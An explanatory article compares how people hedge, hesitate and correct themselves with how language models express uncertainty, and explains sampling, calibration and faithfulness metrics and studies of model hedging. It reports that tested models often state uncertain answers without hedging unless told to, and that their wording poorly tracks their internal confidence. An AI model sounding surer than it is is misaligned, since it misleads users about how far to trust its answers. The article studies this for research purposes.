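# Whether language models express uncertainty and correct themselves as people do

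## How people hedge and correct themselves, and how language models produce text

Language models are computer programs that produce text, most often in reply to something a person has typed. People ask them about medicine, law and their own software, and readers have to decide how far to trust the replies. Replies from other people contain signs that help with this decision. People say "probably" or "I think" before a claim they doubt, pause, start a word and drop it, and take back things that turn out to be wrong. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied whether text from language models carries comparable signs, and whether readers can rely on them. This comparison needs a human baseline, and human habits vary a great deal with the setting.

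In a 1993 experiment, the psychologists Smith and Clark asked students questions such as "In which sport is the Stanley Cup awarded?" *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002) transcribes one student's reply as 1.4 seconds of silence, "um", another second of silence, and "hockey". Another speaker might have said "basketb–, no, hockey, I think". An encyclopedia would state the answer without hesitation, in a sentence like "The Stanley Cup is the championship trophy of the National Hockey League", and a language model would most likely produce something similar. A model could also begin with "The Stanley Cup is a basketball trophy" and continue with "Actually, that is wrong. It is an ice hockey trophy."

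The student's "um" is a filler, a sound that fills a gap in speech. Breaking off "basketb–" and replacing it is a self-repair, in which a speaker interrupts and corrects an utterance while still producing it. "I think" is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim. A booster, such as "definitely", strengthens it. Hedges, boosters and any other wording that signals how sure the writer is are called epistemic markers. The model's "Actually, that is wrong" is a retraction, an unprompted acknowledgment in the same text that something just stated is wrong. A reply that withdrew basketball and settled on lacrosse would still contain a retraction, even though the new answer is also wrong.

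### Self-repair in speech

Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, analysed in detail how speakers repair their own speech. He asked 53 Dutch-speaking adults to describe patterns of coloured dots joined by lines, clearly enough that a listener could draw each pattern from the tape. The 2,809 descriptions contained 959 repairs, about one for every three descriptions, though individual speakers made between 1 and 49.

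One of these repairs runs, in English, "Go from left again to, uh …, from pink again to blue". The speaker said "left" by mistake, carried on for three more syllables, stopped, said "uh", then went back to "from" and gave the corrected version. "Uh" is an editing term, a small word that often fills the gap between stopping and starting again. Speakers used an editing term in 58% of the repairs and "uh" in 30%.

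About 42% of the repairs corrected an error. In another 30%, the original words were true but not quite suitable, as when a speaker changed "a blue spot" to "a blue disc". In a further 25%, the speaker hesitated or repeated a word and then went on without changing anything. Speakers used an editing term in 62% of error repairs but only 28% of the repairs that refined a correct phrase, and of 20 uses of the Dutch word for "no", 17 followed a wrong word. A listener can therefore often tell from the editing term whether to discard the earlier words or refine them.

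Levelt found that people mostly stop as soon as they notice trouble, even in the middle of a phrase, but tend to finish a word if it is correct. Speakers cut a word off partway in 23% of error repairs and only 7% of other repairs. He took this to mean that breaking off a word signals to the listener that the word itself is wrong. In about a quarter of all repairs, the speaker had already continued for a syllable or more past the problem.

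Levelt checked every colour name in the recordings against the pattern it described. Speakers corrected 218 wrong colour names and left 254 uncorrected, a correction rate of 46%. The rate rose to 57% when the wrong word came at the end of a phrase and fell to about 15% at some earlier positions. Speakers may have noticed some errors without correcting them, so 46% is a minimum for how often they noticed. Expecting a language model to retract every false statement holds it to a higher standard than these adults met when naming colours.

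Levelt favoured the view that speakers catch the errors they catch by using the same machinery they use to understand other people. On this view, they listen to themselves, including to the inner speech that comes before the voice, and compare what they hear with what they meant. The repairs in which nothing changes fit this account, since they suggest that a speaker can stop a word before it comes out. On the rival account, speakers have direct access to the workings of speech production and detect errors there. Levelt conceded that the evidence did not yet settle the matter.

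Levelt's speakers were talking to a tape recorder. In conversation, the listener could also correct mistakes, but speakers usually correct their own. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks used recordings of everyday talk to explain why in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977). They give no counts, and describe self-correction only as "vastly more common" than correction by others. Their explanation is that the speaker gets the first chance to make a correction, within the same turn, and a second in the short pause after it. One speaker, having just said that a store had terra cotta floors, used that pause to replace the whole claim (a retraction, in the terms above): "Not terra cotta. Terrazzo." The listener gets a turn only after that pause, and listeners tend to hold back, often leaving a slight silence in which the speaker can still make a correction.

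When listeners step in, they mostly signal the problem with "Huh?", "Who?" or a repeated phrase, and let the speaker fix it. In one recording, a boy playing tag counts "six, eleven eight nine ten". A girl waits until he has finished and asks "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?" He repeats the mistake. A second girl says "Eleven?", and he then says "Seven, eight, nine, ten".

The distinction between starting a repair and completing it also applies to chatbots. A user who types "Are you sure?" has started the repair. A correction that follows shows how the model responds to a hint, but it is weak evidence about whether the model would have retracted the claim unprompted. Schegloff and colleagues also caution that the number of repairs in a conversation is a poor measure of the number of errors, because people repair things that contain no audible mistake and leave some obvious mistakes uncorrected.

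### How often speakers hesitate, and what it reveals

Linguists group fillers, repetitions, false starts and repairs as disfluencies. *Preliminaries to a theory of speech disfluencies* (Shriberg, 1994) showed that these supposedly irregular events follow regular patterns. *To `errrr' is human* (Shriberg, 2001) compared American English speakers in telephone conversations with strangers, in calls to a travel agent, and while booking imaginary trips by talking to a computer. They produced about 6 disfluencies per 100 words in both kinds of call and 0.8 when talking to the computer.

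Some of that gap arose because people talking to the computer pressed a button to record, so they could plan a sentence first. Fillers, repeated words and false starts were much rarer with the computer, but speakers replaced one word with another at roughly the same rate in all three settings. Shriberg suggests that fillers, repetitions and false starts help two people coordinate a conversation, while slips and their corrections reflect basic difficulty in putting a message into words. If so, a text could lose most of its hesitation merely because there was no human partner and plenty of time to plan, and we could infer little from that about the ability to correct a wrong word.

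There is no single human rate of disfluency to compare a model with. Disfluency also rises with sentence length, both at the start and in the middle of sentences, presumably because longer sentences take more planning. Rates vary widely between people too, and among 100 telephone speakers some had about three times the average. Counting only disfluencies that involve self-correction, Nakatani and Hirschberg (1994) put the share at roughly 10% of spontaneous utterances, based on earlier studies of large speech collections.

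Researchers disagree about what fillers tell the listener. Clark and Fox Tree argue that "uh" and "um" are English words, with "uh" meaning that a short delay is coming and "um" a longer one. In their main collection, of British face-to-face conversations, a further delay followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh" 29% of the time. The same difference appeared in messages left on answering machines, where no one can interrupt, which counts against the older idea that fillers only keep the speaker's turn. Levelt, in a book that followed his 1983 study, argued instead that "uh" is a symptom of recent trouble and has no meaning in itself. In the 1983 data, "uh" was more common when the trouble was recent. It occurred in 33% of word repairs in which the speaker broke off inside the wrong word, against 15% of those in which the speaker had already moved past it.

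An "um" or a "perhaps" in a language model's output can at best be a signal, because written text contains no involuntary sounds. Unlike a symptom, which is informative because the speaker cannot help it, a signal is informative only as long as the speaker uses it honestly and competently.

People hesitate more when they are less sure of an answer. Smith and Clark asked 25 students 40 questions each in conversation. The right answers were single words, so the students had no grammar to plan. According to Clark and Fox Tree, the time from the end of the question to the answer was 2.23 seconds when there was no filler, 2.65 seconds with "uh" and 8.83 seconds with "um". The students had to choose "uh" or "um" before they had found the answer, so they must have had some estimate of how long the search would take. The experiment also measured their feeling of knowing, which is the sense that an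 answer is somewhere in memory. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) reports that students with a weak feeling of knowing took longer, hesitated more, used rising intonation more often and added more expressions of doubt. The students' feeling of knowing was consistent with their results on a later multiple-choice test of the same questions.

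Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, repeated the experiment and then found that listeners could use the pauses, fillers and intonation to judge what the speaker knew. Paige and colleagues describe those judgements as accurate.

A drawback of this sensitivity is that people also respond to fillers that do not reflect any difficulty. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025), people played a naming game with a speech agent whose lines were recorded in advance. For one group, the researchers scripted the lines to begin with "uh" or "um". Over the course of the game, people's ratings of competence and dependability fell for the fluent agent but held steady for the hesitant one.

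### Hedges, and the other work they do

The linguist George Lakoff brought the word "hedge" into linguistics in the early 1970s to describe words that blur the edges of a category, as in calling a penguin "sort of" a bird, rather than words that express doubt. In the same years, Robin Lakoff treated hedges as a mark of the powerless style that society expected of women. Later writers separated two functions of hedges, which Paige and colleagues set out with examples from a 1982 paper by Prince and others. An approximator, such as "sort of", makes the claim less exact. A shield leaves the claim unchanged but changes the speaker's relation to it, either by weakening commitment ("I think his feet were blue") or by passing responsibility to someone else ("According to her estimates").

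Shields are a clearer expression of doubt than approximators like "about", because a person can be certain that a town has "about" forty thousand inhabitants. Counts of hedges often mix the two, and the totals depend heavily on which expressions are counted.

Paige and colleagues counted hedges in 63 spoken retellings of a Road Runner cartoon by 21 people. They used a broad definition that included "maybe" and "I guess", but also "kind of", "or something", and certain uses of "like", "just" and "you know". At least one hedge appeared in 26% of the lines, and hedges made up about 4% of the words. In a collection of tutoring conversations, the comparable figure was 14% of turns. Even a careful human coder has to look at context, because "I think" may be a hedge or, particularly after someone has asked "So what do you think?", a plain statement of opinion.

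The cartoon speakers hedged most on the first telling and least when repeating the story to the same listener. Practice may explain part of that, but it less easily explains another result in the paper, from an experiment in which pairs of people had to match pictures without seeing each other. One speaker began with "a car, sort of silvery purple colored" and by the fifth round was saying "the purple car". The partners had agreed on a name for the car by then, so the tentative wording was no longer needed, even though the speaker's view of the car had not improved.

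People also hedge to be polite. A hedge can soften criticism or leave the other person room to disagree, and a tutor who says "maybe you should subtract first" may have no doubt about the arithmetic. One study of peer tutoring, which Paige and colleagues cite, found that students solved problems more successfully when their tutors hedged. Hedges therefore don't reliably measure uncertainty in people or machines, and a text could contain fewer hedges than human speech because it is less tactful.

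When psychologists ask people to answer hard general-knowledge questions and estimate the percentage chance that each answer is right, the estimates are usually higher than the share of answers that are right. This is compatible with what Smith and Clark found, because a person can be too sure overall and still give a listener useful information by being more doubtful about the answers that turn out wrong.

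### What finished prose leaves out

Fillers and self-repairs rarely appear in print, but hedges are common in writing. People who recalled a film clip together by text message still hedged, though they used fewer words. Hedges are also a normal part of scholarly writing. The applied linguist Ken Hyland counted them in published research articles and found more in the humanities and social sciences than in physics and engineering. They are also more common in an article's discussion section, where researchers interpret their results, than in its methods section. A physicist who writes "may" less often than a philosopher is following the conventions of the field, and perhaps making claims that are easier to settle.

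Retractions rarely appear in finished writing, because a writer who notices a false sentence in a draft can delete it before anyone reads it. Researchers study this process with keystroke logging, in which a program records every key press and its timing, including pauses and deletions. Logs of even short essays record writers going back to replace anything from single letters to whole paragraphs. Readers see almost none of these changes. The corrections they do see are the occasional "or rather" that an author has chosen to keep and the formal corrections issued after publication, when deleting is no longer possible.

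Published text is thus a fair standard for how often a model's answers should hedge, allowing for subject and genre, but a poor measure of how often people change their minds. The same person may make far more visible corrections in a telephone call than in an encyclopedia article.

### How a language model produces text

A model handles text in units called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the result back into the model, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. Training begins by adjusting the model's internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the token that comes next in a vast quantity of existing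 writing.

The picking usually involves chance. The model first gives each token i a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T, the temperature, controls how much the choice favours the leading candidates. Suppose that after "The Stanley Cup is a trophy in" a model at T = 1 gives "hockey" a probability of 0.80, "basketball" 0.15 and "lacrosse" 0.05. (The numbers are invented, and a real model would spread a little probability over many other tokens.) Drawing at random, the software will pick "lacrosse" in one run out of twenty. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become 0.96, 0.03 and 0.004, and as T approaches zero the result is "hockey" every time.

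So a false word can appear in a reply even though the model gave a true one sixteen times the probability. The probabilities also show uncertainty that the words don't. "Hockey" looks the same whether its probability was 0.99 or 0.40, so an ordinary reader with a single reply can't tell the difference. A researcher with access to the probabilities can read them directly, and one without access can ask the same question many times and see how often the answer changes.

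People take longer to find a difficult word, and listeners can hear the delay. A standard model does about the same amount of computation for a token it assigns a probability of 0.40 as for one it assigns 0.99, so difficulty does not cause a pause. Doubt can reach the reader only through words, which the model has to generate like any others. In "I think it is hockey", the model generates "I think" before any token naming a sport. A well-placed hedge therefore depends on what the model has already computed about the answer to come. Smith and Clark's students were in a similar position when they chose between "uh" and "um".

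Once the software has added a token to the text, the token normally stays. The vocabulary has no backspace, and the loop has no step for removing tokens, although some experimental methods add one. If the model has produced "lacrosse" by mistake, it predicts every later token from text that includes that word. It can build on the mistake, with a sentence about lacrosse leagues, or withdraw it, with "Actually, that is wrong". Which is more probable depends on training. According to one theoretical argument, models learn to build on mistakes because they are trained on finished prose, from which writers have already deleted their errors.

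A model resembles a speaker more than a writer because it can't take back a word and can correct it only by adding more. Levelt proposed that speakers listen to their own speech, and a model does something roughly similar, since everything it has produced comes back to it as input. In Levelt's account, speakers also check their words against an intended message. Whether anything in a model serves that purpose is an empirical question. Readers are used to polished prose having been revised, but a model's answer, which looks just as polished, may have had no revision.

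### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Developers train models in stages, and hedging and correction can change at each stage. A base model has had only the first, in which it learns to predict the next token of existing text. Given a question about the Stanley Cup, it may produce an answer or four more quiz questions, depending on what kind of document the text resembles. "Uh" and broken-off words are likely if the text looks like a transcript of a telephone call, but not if it looks like an encyclopedia. How much a base model hedges therefore depends on the text it is continuing, and a figure for its hedging means little without that text.

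An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to answer requests helpfully. Developers typically show it examples of good replies, then adjust it according to which of several replies people, or models standing in for them, prefer. The resulting model writes fairly consistently like an assistant answering a question, and is what most users mean by a chatbot. Because this training rewards whatever the judges prefer, a preference for confident answers can make the model's wording more confident without changing how often its answers are right.

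A reasoning model has learned to write out extended working, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. The trace can be many times longer than the answer. Much of the training for this uses problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and rewards the model when its final answer is correct. Traces contain many words such as "Wait" and "However", which are called correction markers because they often open a reconsideration. Traces commonly include a wrong claim followed by "Wait, that can't be right".

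A reasoning model produces its trace in the same way as any other text, one token after another with no deletion. The trace stays in the input while the model produces the answer, but many products show the user only a summary of it, or nothing. The model can therefore make a mistake in the trace, correct it there, and give an answer that contains no retraction. This is somewhat like a writer revising in private, except that the model cannot delete the mistake. For example, a reader who sees only the answer "The Stanley Cup is an ice hockey trophy" cannot tell whether the trace first called it a lacrosse trophy.

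## How expressed confidence is measured and compared

Researchers judge how a model expresses doubt by one of three standards. Its wording is humanlike if it matches how people write and talk, faithful if it matches the model's internal confidence, and calibrated if it matches the truth. Studies often mix these standards, although a text can meet one and fail the others.

Suppose a model answers 100 trivia questions, gets 60 right, and begins every answer with "I think". If readers take "I think" to mean a 60% chance, the wording is perfectly calibrated. It is not faithful if the model was nearly certain of some answers and guessing at others, because the wording is the same for both. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) describes the reverse case. A model trained on conspiracy forums might be very confident of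 a falsehood and state it without hedging, which would be faithful but badly calibrated. Sounding human is a third standard, separate from the other two. A model could sound human by copying a nervous student's hedges and still be neither calibrated nor faithful. One that put an accurate percentage after every sentence might be both, but it would not sound like a person.

Yona and colleagues prefer faithfulness to calibration as a goal. Calibration requires a model to tell its true statements from its false ones, and models are worst at this where a warning would matter most. Faithfulness requires a model to report its internal confidence, which is always available in principle. But a patient asking about a drug wants to know whether the answer is right, and a faithful report of misplaced confidence does not help with that.

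### The case for imitating people

In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) argue that models should express doubt much as people do. They reviewed 53 papers on how models put uncertainty into words and found that 61% of the methods used numbers, such as a score from 1 to 100. Only 19% expressed doubt through the wording of the answer.

Ulmer and colleagues argue that people talk to chatbots as they would to a person and use the same habits to avoid being misled, such as asking whether the source is reliable and the content plausible. These habits work poorly on a chatbot because users can't inspect its reasoning and often don't know the subject. They argue that familiar signs of doubt would help, and that numbers are a questionable substitute because "65%" can suggest a precision the model does not have. They also cite experiments in which confident speakers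 persuaded people at first but, once proved wrong, lost more credibility than speakers who had hedged.

One objection to having models copy people is that people are overconfident about general knowledge, and much of their hedging is social. Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge that people hedge more when they speak to a manager or a teacher, and when the consequences are serious. Listeners allow for this, so they interpret "possible" deafness as more likely than "possible" insomnia even when the two conditions are equally common. A model that copied these habits would hedge partly according to the reader's status, which would make its hedges a worse guide to how likely the answer is to be right.

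Language models express uncertainty differently depending on the role they are given. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models under different role-plays. In a neutral setting, most of the models expressed uncertainty in words only, in numbers only, or not at all. When playing a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both words and numbers. Ulmer and colleagues consider this variation a fault, though people behave similarly, and want models to use the same expression for similarly likely things in every conversation. They therefore want models to copy only some human habits, chiefly the use of ordinary words with steady meanings. This means that resemblance to people can't be the only standard, and that someone also has to check whether the confidence a model expresses matches how often it is right.

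### Counting markers

The simplest measure is the number of epistemic markers per word. A researcher lists the markers and has a program count them in the text. To avoid miscounts, Ulmer and colleagues subtract cases where one marker appears inside another, as "possible" does in "impossible", and remove negated forms using a list they compiled by hand.

*When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) tested how far word lists can misjudge certainty. Chen used a word list to score 85 interviews with four public commentators on economics, technology and geopolitics, then had a language model classify all 32,625 sentences as emphatic, hedged or neutral. For one speaker, the investor Ray Dalio, the list marked 547 sentences as highly certain. The model classified 223 of these (41%) differently, 135 as hedged and 88 as neutral.

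In one of these sentences Dalio says he can be "never absolutely totally confident", but "never" and "absolutely" are on the list as signs of certainty. In another he talks about having "a certain body", where "certain" means "particular". In a third he calls his measures "sort of clear", and the list has no entry for "sort of". Chen sorts the errors into three kinds: missing the grammar of a sentence, missing a word's second meaning, and having no category for words that soften nearby words. A longer list would help only with the third kind, and only partly, because the program would still have to identify which word "sort of" softens.

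The 41% figure shows only that two instruments disagreed, because no human coder checked the sentences. Chen's headline result is weaker evidence against word lists than the misread sentences are. By word count, certain-sounding and gloomy language rose and fell together from month to month in all four speakers, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.93. Two standard lists, one of them Hyland's, gave much the same result. When the language model classified the sentences instead, no speaker showed a significant positive link. But Chen's formula divides each month's total matches by the average length of one interview, so a month with five interviews scores about five times as high on every list as a month with one. That alone would make any two lists move together.

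Counts are still useful for comparing large bodies of similar text, where the errors should be about equally common on both sides. They are riskier for comparing an interview with an encyclopedia article, because phrases that can be miscounted, such as "sort of" and "a certain", are not equally common in the two. Counts also don't measure how sure "almost certainly" or "certainly" sounds, whether they treat the two as separate boosters or as one.

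### From phrases to numbers

To compare wording with a probability, a researcher has to give each phrase a number. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) opens with an officer telling colleagues that an airfield in aerial photographs is "almost certainly" military and that its owners might "possibly" develop it further. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, tried to get agreement on a definite range of odds for each such expression. According to the CIA's note to the essay, these efforts "did not prevail".

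Fagen-Ulmschneider (2019), in *Perception of Probability Words*, asked 123 people, mostly undergraduates, what chance they took 17 such phrases to convey. Their answers were fairly close to Kent's proposals:

| Phrase | Kent's value and range | Survey median and middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% (87–99) | 95% (90–98) |
| Probable | 75% (63–87) | 70% (60–75) |
| About even | 50% (40–60) | 50% (50–50) |
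| Probably not | 30% (20–40) | 25% (15–30) |

Medians don't show how much people disagree about what a phrase means. Fagen-Ulmschneider also describes an older test on 23 NATO officers, who did not keep to Kent's scale even though they knew it. Across the studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people used or understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%. A much larger dataset, Kucharski's *CAPphrase* (2026), contains the probabilities that more than 5,000 people gave for 19 phrases. Kucharski also asked them which of two phrases conveyed the higher probability, and repeated one pair at the end to see how often they contradicted themselves.

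Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether language models interpret phrases of uncertainty, such as "likely", as people do. They showed 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought it was, in steps of five points. They chose statements that no outsider could check, so that people would judge the phrase rather than the fact. Ten language models then answered the same kind of question about the same 14 phrases.

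Belem and colleagues scored each answer by the share of people who had given the same one. An individual person matched 17.6% of the others on average, while GPT-4 matched 24.4% and Google's Gemini 25.4%. Seven of the ten models did significantly better than the average individual. But the score favors the most popular answer, and always choosing it would score 27.6%. The models' answers clustered much more tightly than people's, so they reproduced the typical reading of a phrase without the variety of readings.

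The models' own information about a statement also affected how they rated the speaker's confidence in it. When Belem and colleagues switched to checkable statements, the six best models rated the same phrase 7 points less confident, on average, when the statement was false than when it was true. The difference was much smaller for people. Many studies use a language model to grade how confident an answer sounds, and a grader that can produce the right answer itself may rate wrong answers as less confident. The model being tested would then look better calibrated than its wording justifies.

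### Internal confidence and faithfulness

To measure faithfulness, researchers also need a number for how sure the model is, apart from its wording. If they can see the token probabilities, they can multiply them. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Longer answers tend to get lower products because more probabilities are multiplied, so researchers often use the geometric mean, here √0.36 = 0.6, or its inverse, called perplexity. They can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability the model gives to "true".

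Token probabilities have a weakness that length correction does not cure. A model may split its probability between "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" as Barack Obama's birthplace and seem unsure, although the two answers agree. Repeated sampling avoids this. Yona and colleagues ask the model the same question k more times, with k = 20, and count how many new answers contradict the original assertion A:

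conf(A) = 1 − (number of contradicting answers) / k

Agreement between repeated answers measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake twenty times gets the highest possible score. Sampling the same model at a higher temperature also tends to produce more disagreement, and so a lower score.

For expressed confidence, Yona and colleagues use decisiveness, the probability that a reader would give the assertion judging only by how the response puts it. They define the faithfulness of a response with n assertions as

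faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

If a model answers "It is hockey", with a decisiveness of 1, and 5 of 20 new answers name another sport, its internal confidence and faithfulness are both 0.75. "It is probably hockey", with a decisiveness of 0.7, would have a faithfulness of 0.95. The formula penalises hedging too much and hedging too little equally.

If a model's internal confidence is usually high, it can get a high plain average on these scores without ever hedging, because the confidence it expresses will seldom be far from its internal confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore group the answers by internal confidence and give each group equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, as does one that hedges at random.

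They tested five models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini families on two sets of factual questions. Without an instruction to hedge, the models never did so, even when repeated sampling showed that they were unsure, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised scores slightly, but most stayed below 0.6. The highest was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one set of questions. The models' hedges were only weakly related to their internal confidence. These models are long out of date, but later researchers have kept the method. *MetaFaith* (2025), for example, uses it and adds a rank correlation, which shows whether a model's more decisive answers are also the ones it is surer of.

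### Calibration error and AUROC

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N answers into groups (bins) of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc is the share of those answers that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. A score of zero means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin.

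Suppose a model answers ten questions. Six answers are plain statements, which count as a confidence of 0.9, and three of them are right. The other four begin with "probably", which counts as 0.7, and three of those are right.

- Plain answers: confidence 0.9, accuracy 0.5, gap 0.4. Their weight is 6/10, so they contribute 0.24.
- "Probably" answers: confidence 0.7, accuracy 0.75, gap 0.05. Their weight is 4/10, so they contribute 0.02.

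The ECE is 0.26. That is a large error, and nearly all of it comes from the plain answers.

Researchers use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure whether a model expresses more confidence in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, which ECE does not show. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that every correct answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is what chance would give.

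In the example there are six correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The correct answer sounds surer in 3 pairs, where a plain correct answer meets the one wrong "probably" answer. Both sound equally sure in 12 pairs: 9 in which both are plain and 3 in which both begin with "probably". In the other 9 pairs the wrong answer sounds surer. The AUROC is (3 + 12 × 0.5) / 24 = 0.375. This is below 0.5, so the hedges point the wrong way, and a reader who trusted the plain answers more would do worse than one who ignored the wording. (Ten answers are far too few to judge a real model.)

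A model can have a perfect ECE and an AUROC no better than chance. If the model had put "I think" before all ten answers, and "I think" counted as 0.6, its ECE would be zero, because six of the ten are right. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because the wording would be the same throughout. A practical advantage of AUROC is that it depends only on how the phrases are ranked. With the original wording, counting "probably" as 0.6 instead of 0.7 would raise the ECE to 0.30 and leave the AUROC at 0.375.

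In their role-play test, Ulmer and colleagues used ECE only for numerical statements of confidence, and found errors as high as 44%. For confidence expressed in words, they used Yule's Y, which doesn't require converting the words to numbers. It equals 1 when boosters accompany only correct answers and hedges only wrong ones, and −1 when the pattern is reversed. The models' scores ranged from −1 to 1. None of these measures covers corrections, so researchers use others for those, such as retraction recall, the share of a model's wrong answers that it takes back.

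### Ten models with and without an instruction to hedge

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) objected in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that earlier work had checked its phrase-to-number conversions against a short list of set phrases, so they built a larger collection. They gave each of four models (GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 200 factual questions with the correct answers, and had it write 10 sentences per question at each of five levels of confidence. They drew 10,000 of the resulting 40,000 sentences and paid crowd workers to rate how confident each one sounded from 0 to 100, with five people rating each sentence.

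Tao and colleagues then discarded most of the ratings, keeping 12,762 of 50,000. They first identified workers who had reliably followed one instruction, to give 0 to any refusal to answer. For each confidence level, they averaged those workers' ratings and discarded any worker's rating more than one standard deviation from that average. They kept only sentences with at least three remaining ratings, which left 1,622: 988 of moderate confidence, 428 low, 131 lowest, 64 high and 11 completely uncertain.

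Some filtering was necessary because a few workers had given refusals a score of 100. But it also removed people who had read a phrase differently in good faith, which is partly why the remaining raters agree. The instructions had also suggested scores, such as 60 for a sentence with "I believe" and 30 for one with "might". Tao and colleagues acknowledge that 30% and 70% could both be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple", and that a single average hides this difference.

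They used these ratings to train a small language model, which they call a mapper, to turn any sentence into a confidence score. They trained it on rated sentences that were left out of the final set and tested it on the 1,622 in that set. Its mean squared error was 51, or a typical miss of about 7 points on the 100-point scale. Asking GPT-5 directly for a score gave an error of 183 (about 14 points), and GPT-5 with the decisiveness instructions from Yona and colleagues gave 278 (about 17). The mapper had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of sentence, rated by the same people. It may be less accurate on hedges that models write unprompted.

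The main experiment used the mapper to score ten models' answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that many models get wrong. Each model answered once with a plain request and once with an added instruction to hedge if it was uncertain, in the same words that Yona and colleagues had used. Both measures improved for all ten models, though by very different amounts. Six of them are shown here:

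| Model | ECE, plain | ECE, told to hedge | AUROC, plain | AUROC, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

With the plain request, readers could learn almost nothing from most of these models' wording about which answers were right. The fall in ECE is weak evidence of improvement, because the questions were so hard that almost any extra hedging would bring confidence closer to accuracy. GPT-5 mini got only about 20% of them right. The rise in AUROC is better evidence, since hedging every answer equally would not produce it. Some of that rise may come from refusals, however. Tao and colleagues count "I don't know" as zero confidence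 when they compute AUROC, but leave it out of the ECE. Yona and colleagues had found that the same instruction raised refusals from 1% to 10%.

Tao and colleagues conclude that models are aware of their uncertainty but need to be told to express it. That is a fair reading for Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT-5 barely changed when told to express uncertainty. They also report that GPT-5's hedges improved when it wrote about 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering.

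Tao and colleagues contrast their results with those of Yona and colleagues, who found that the instruction did little. But the two studies used different models and judged the hedges by different standards. Yona and colleagues compared the hedges with the model's internal confidence, while Tao and colleagues compared them with the truth, so both results could hold even for the same model.

Tao and colleagues also tried to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to hedge without being told to. They sampled ten of its answers to each of 200 questions to measure its consistency, then trained it on sentences whose hedging matched that consistency. With no instruction to hedge, its AUROC on a second set of questions, NQ-Open, rose from 0.50 to 0.73 and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28. On SimpleQA, its AUROC reached only 0.58, below the 0.66 that the untrained model achieved when told to hedge.

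## Theoretical reasons to expect a difference

The models in those tests rarely hedged in a useful way unless told to, even when they gave conflicting answers to the same question. In September 2024, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, published one explanation, which starts from a difference between the text a model learns from and the text it produces.

### A model reading its own words

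Suppose a document opens with a physics professor describing their research and naming the best simulation method in the field. A reader who has never heard of the field can infer that the professor will go on treating this method as the best, and that it probably is the best. A model in training meets countless documents like this, and it predicts them better if it makes the same inferences. The argument then runs:

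1. In training, text comes from outside the model, so each new token may carry information that the model lacks.
2. Using that information improves predictions of the rest of the text, so models learn to update on whatever they have just read.
3. When a model generates text, the tokens come from its own probabilities and carry no such information. If it writes down a fact it did not know, it has made the fact up.
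4. The model updates on its own text anyway, because it learned to do so with all text.
5. Instruction tuning makes the model write like an ideal expert on whatever the user asks about, and an expert's statements deserve a large update.
6. An ideal expert would have known the answer from the start, and so has no reason to write "I was wrong".

Such a model would sound overconfident and rarely retract what it said. nostalgebraist offers this as one of several causes, and only as the default when later training does not discourage it.

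Bayes' rule gives a sense of how large the effect could be. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.3, then reads an author who asserts such claims with probability 0.9 if they are true and 0.1 if they are false. (The numbers are invented.) The probability becomes

P(true | asserted) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

If the model instead sampled the claim from its own probabilities, no informed person has vouched for it, so the probability should stay at 0.3. A model that updates the same way in both cases is 49 percentage points too confident in this one.

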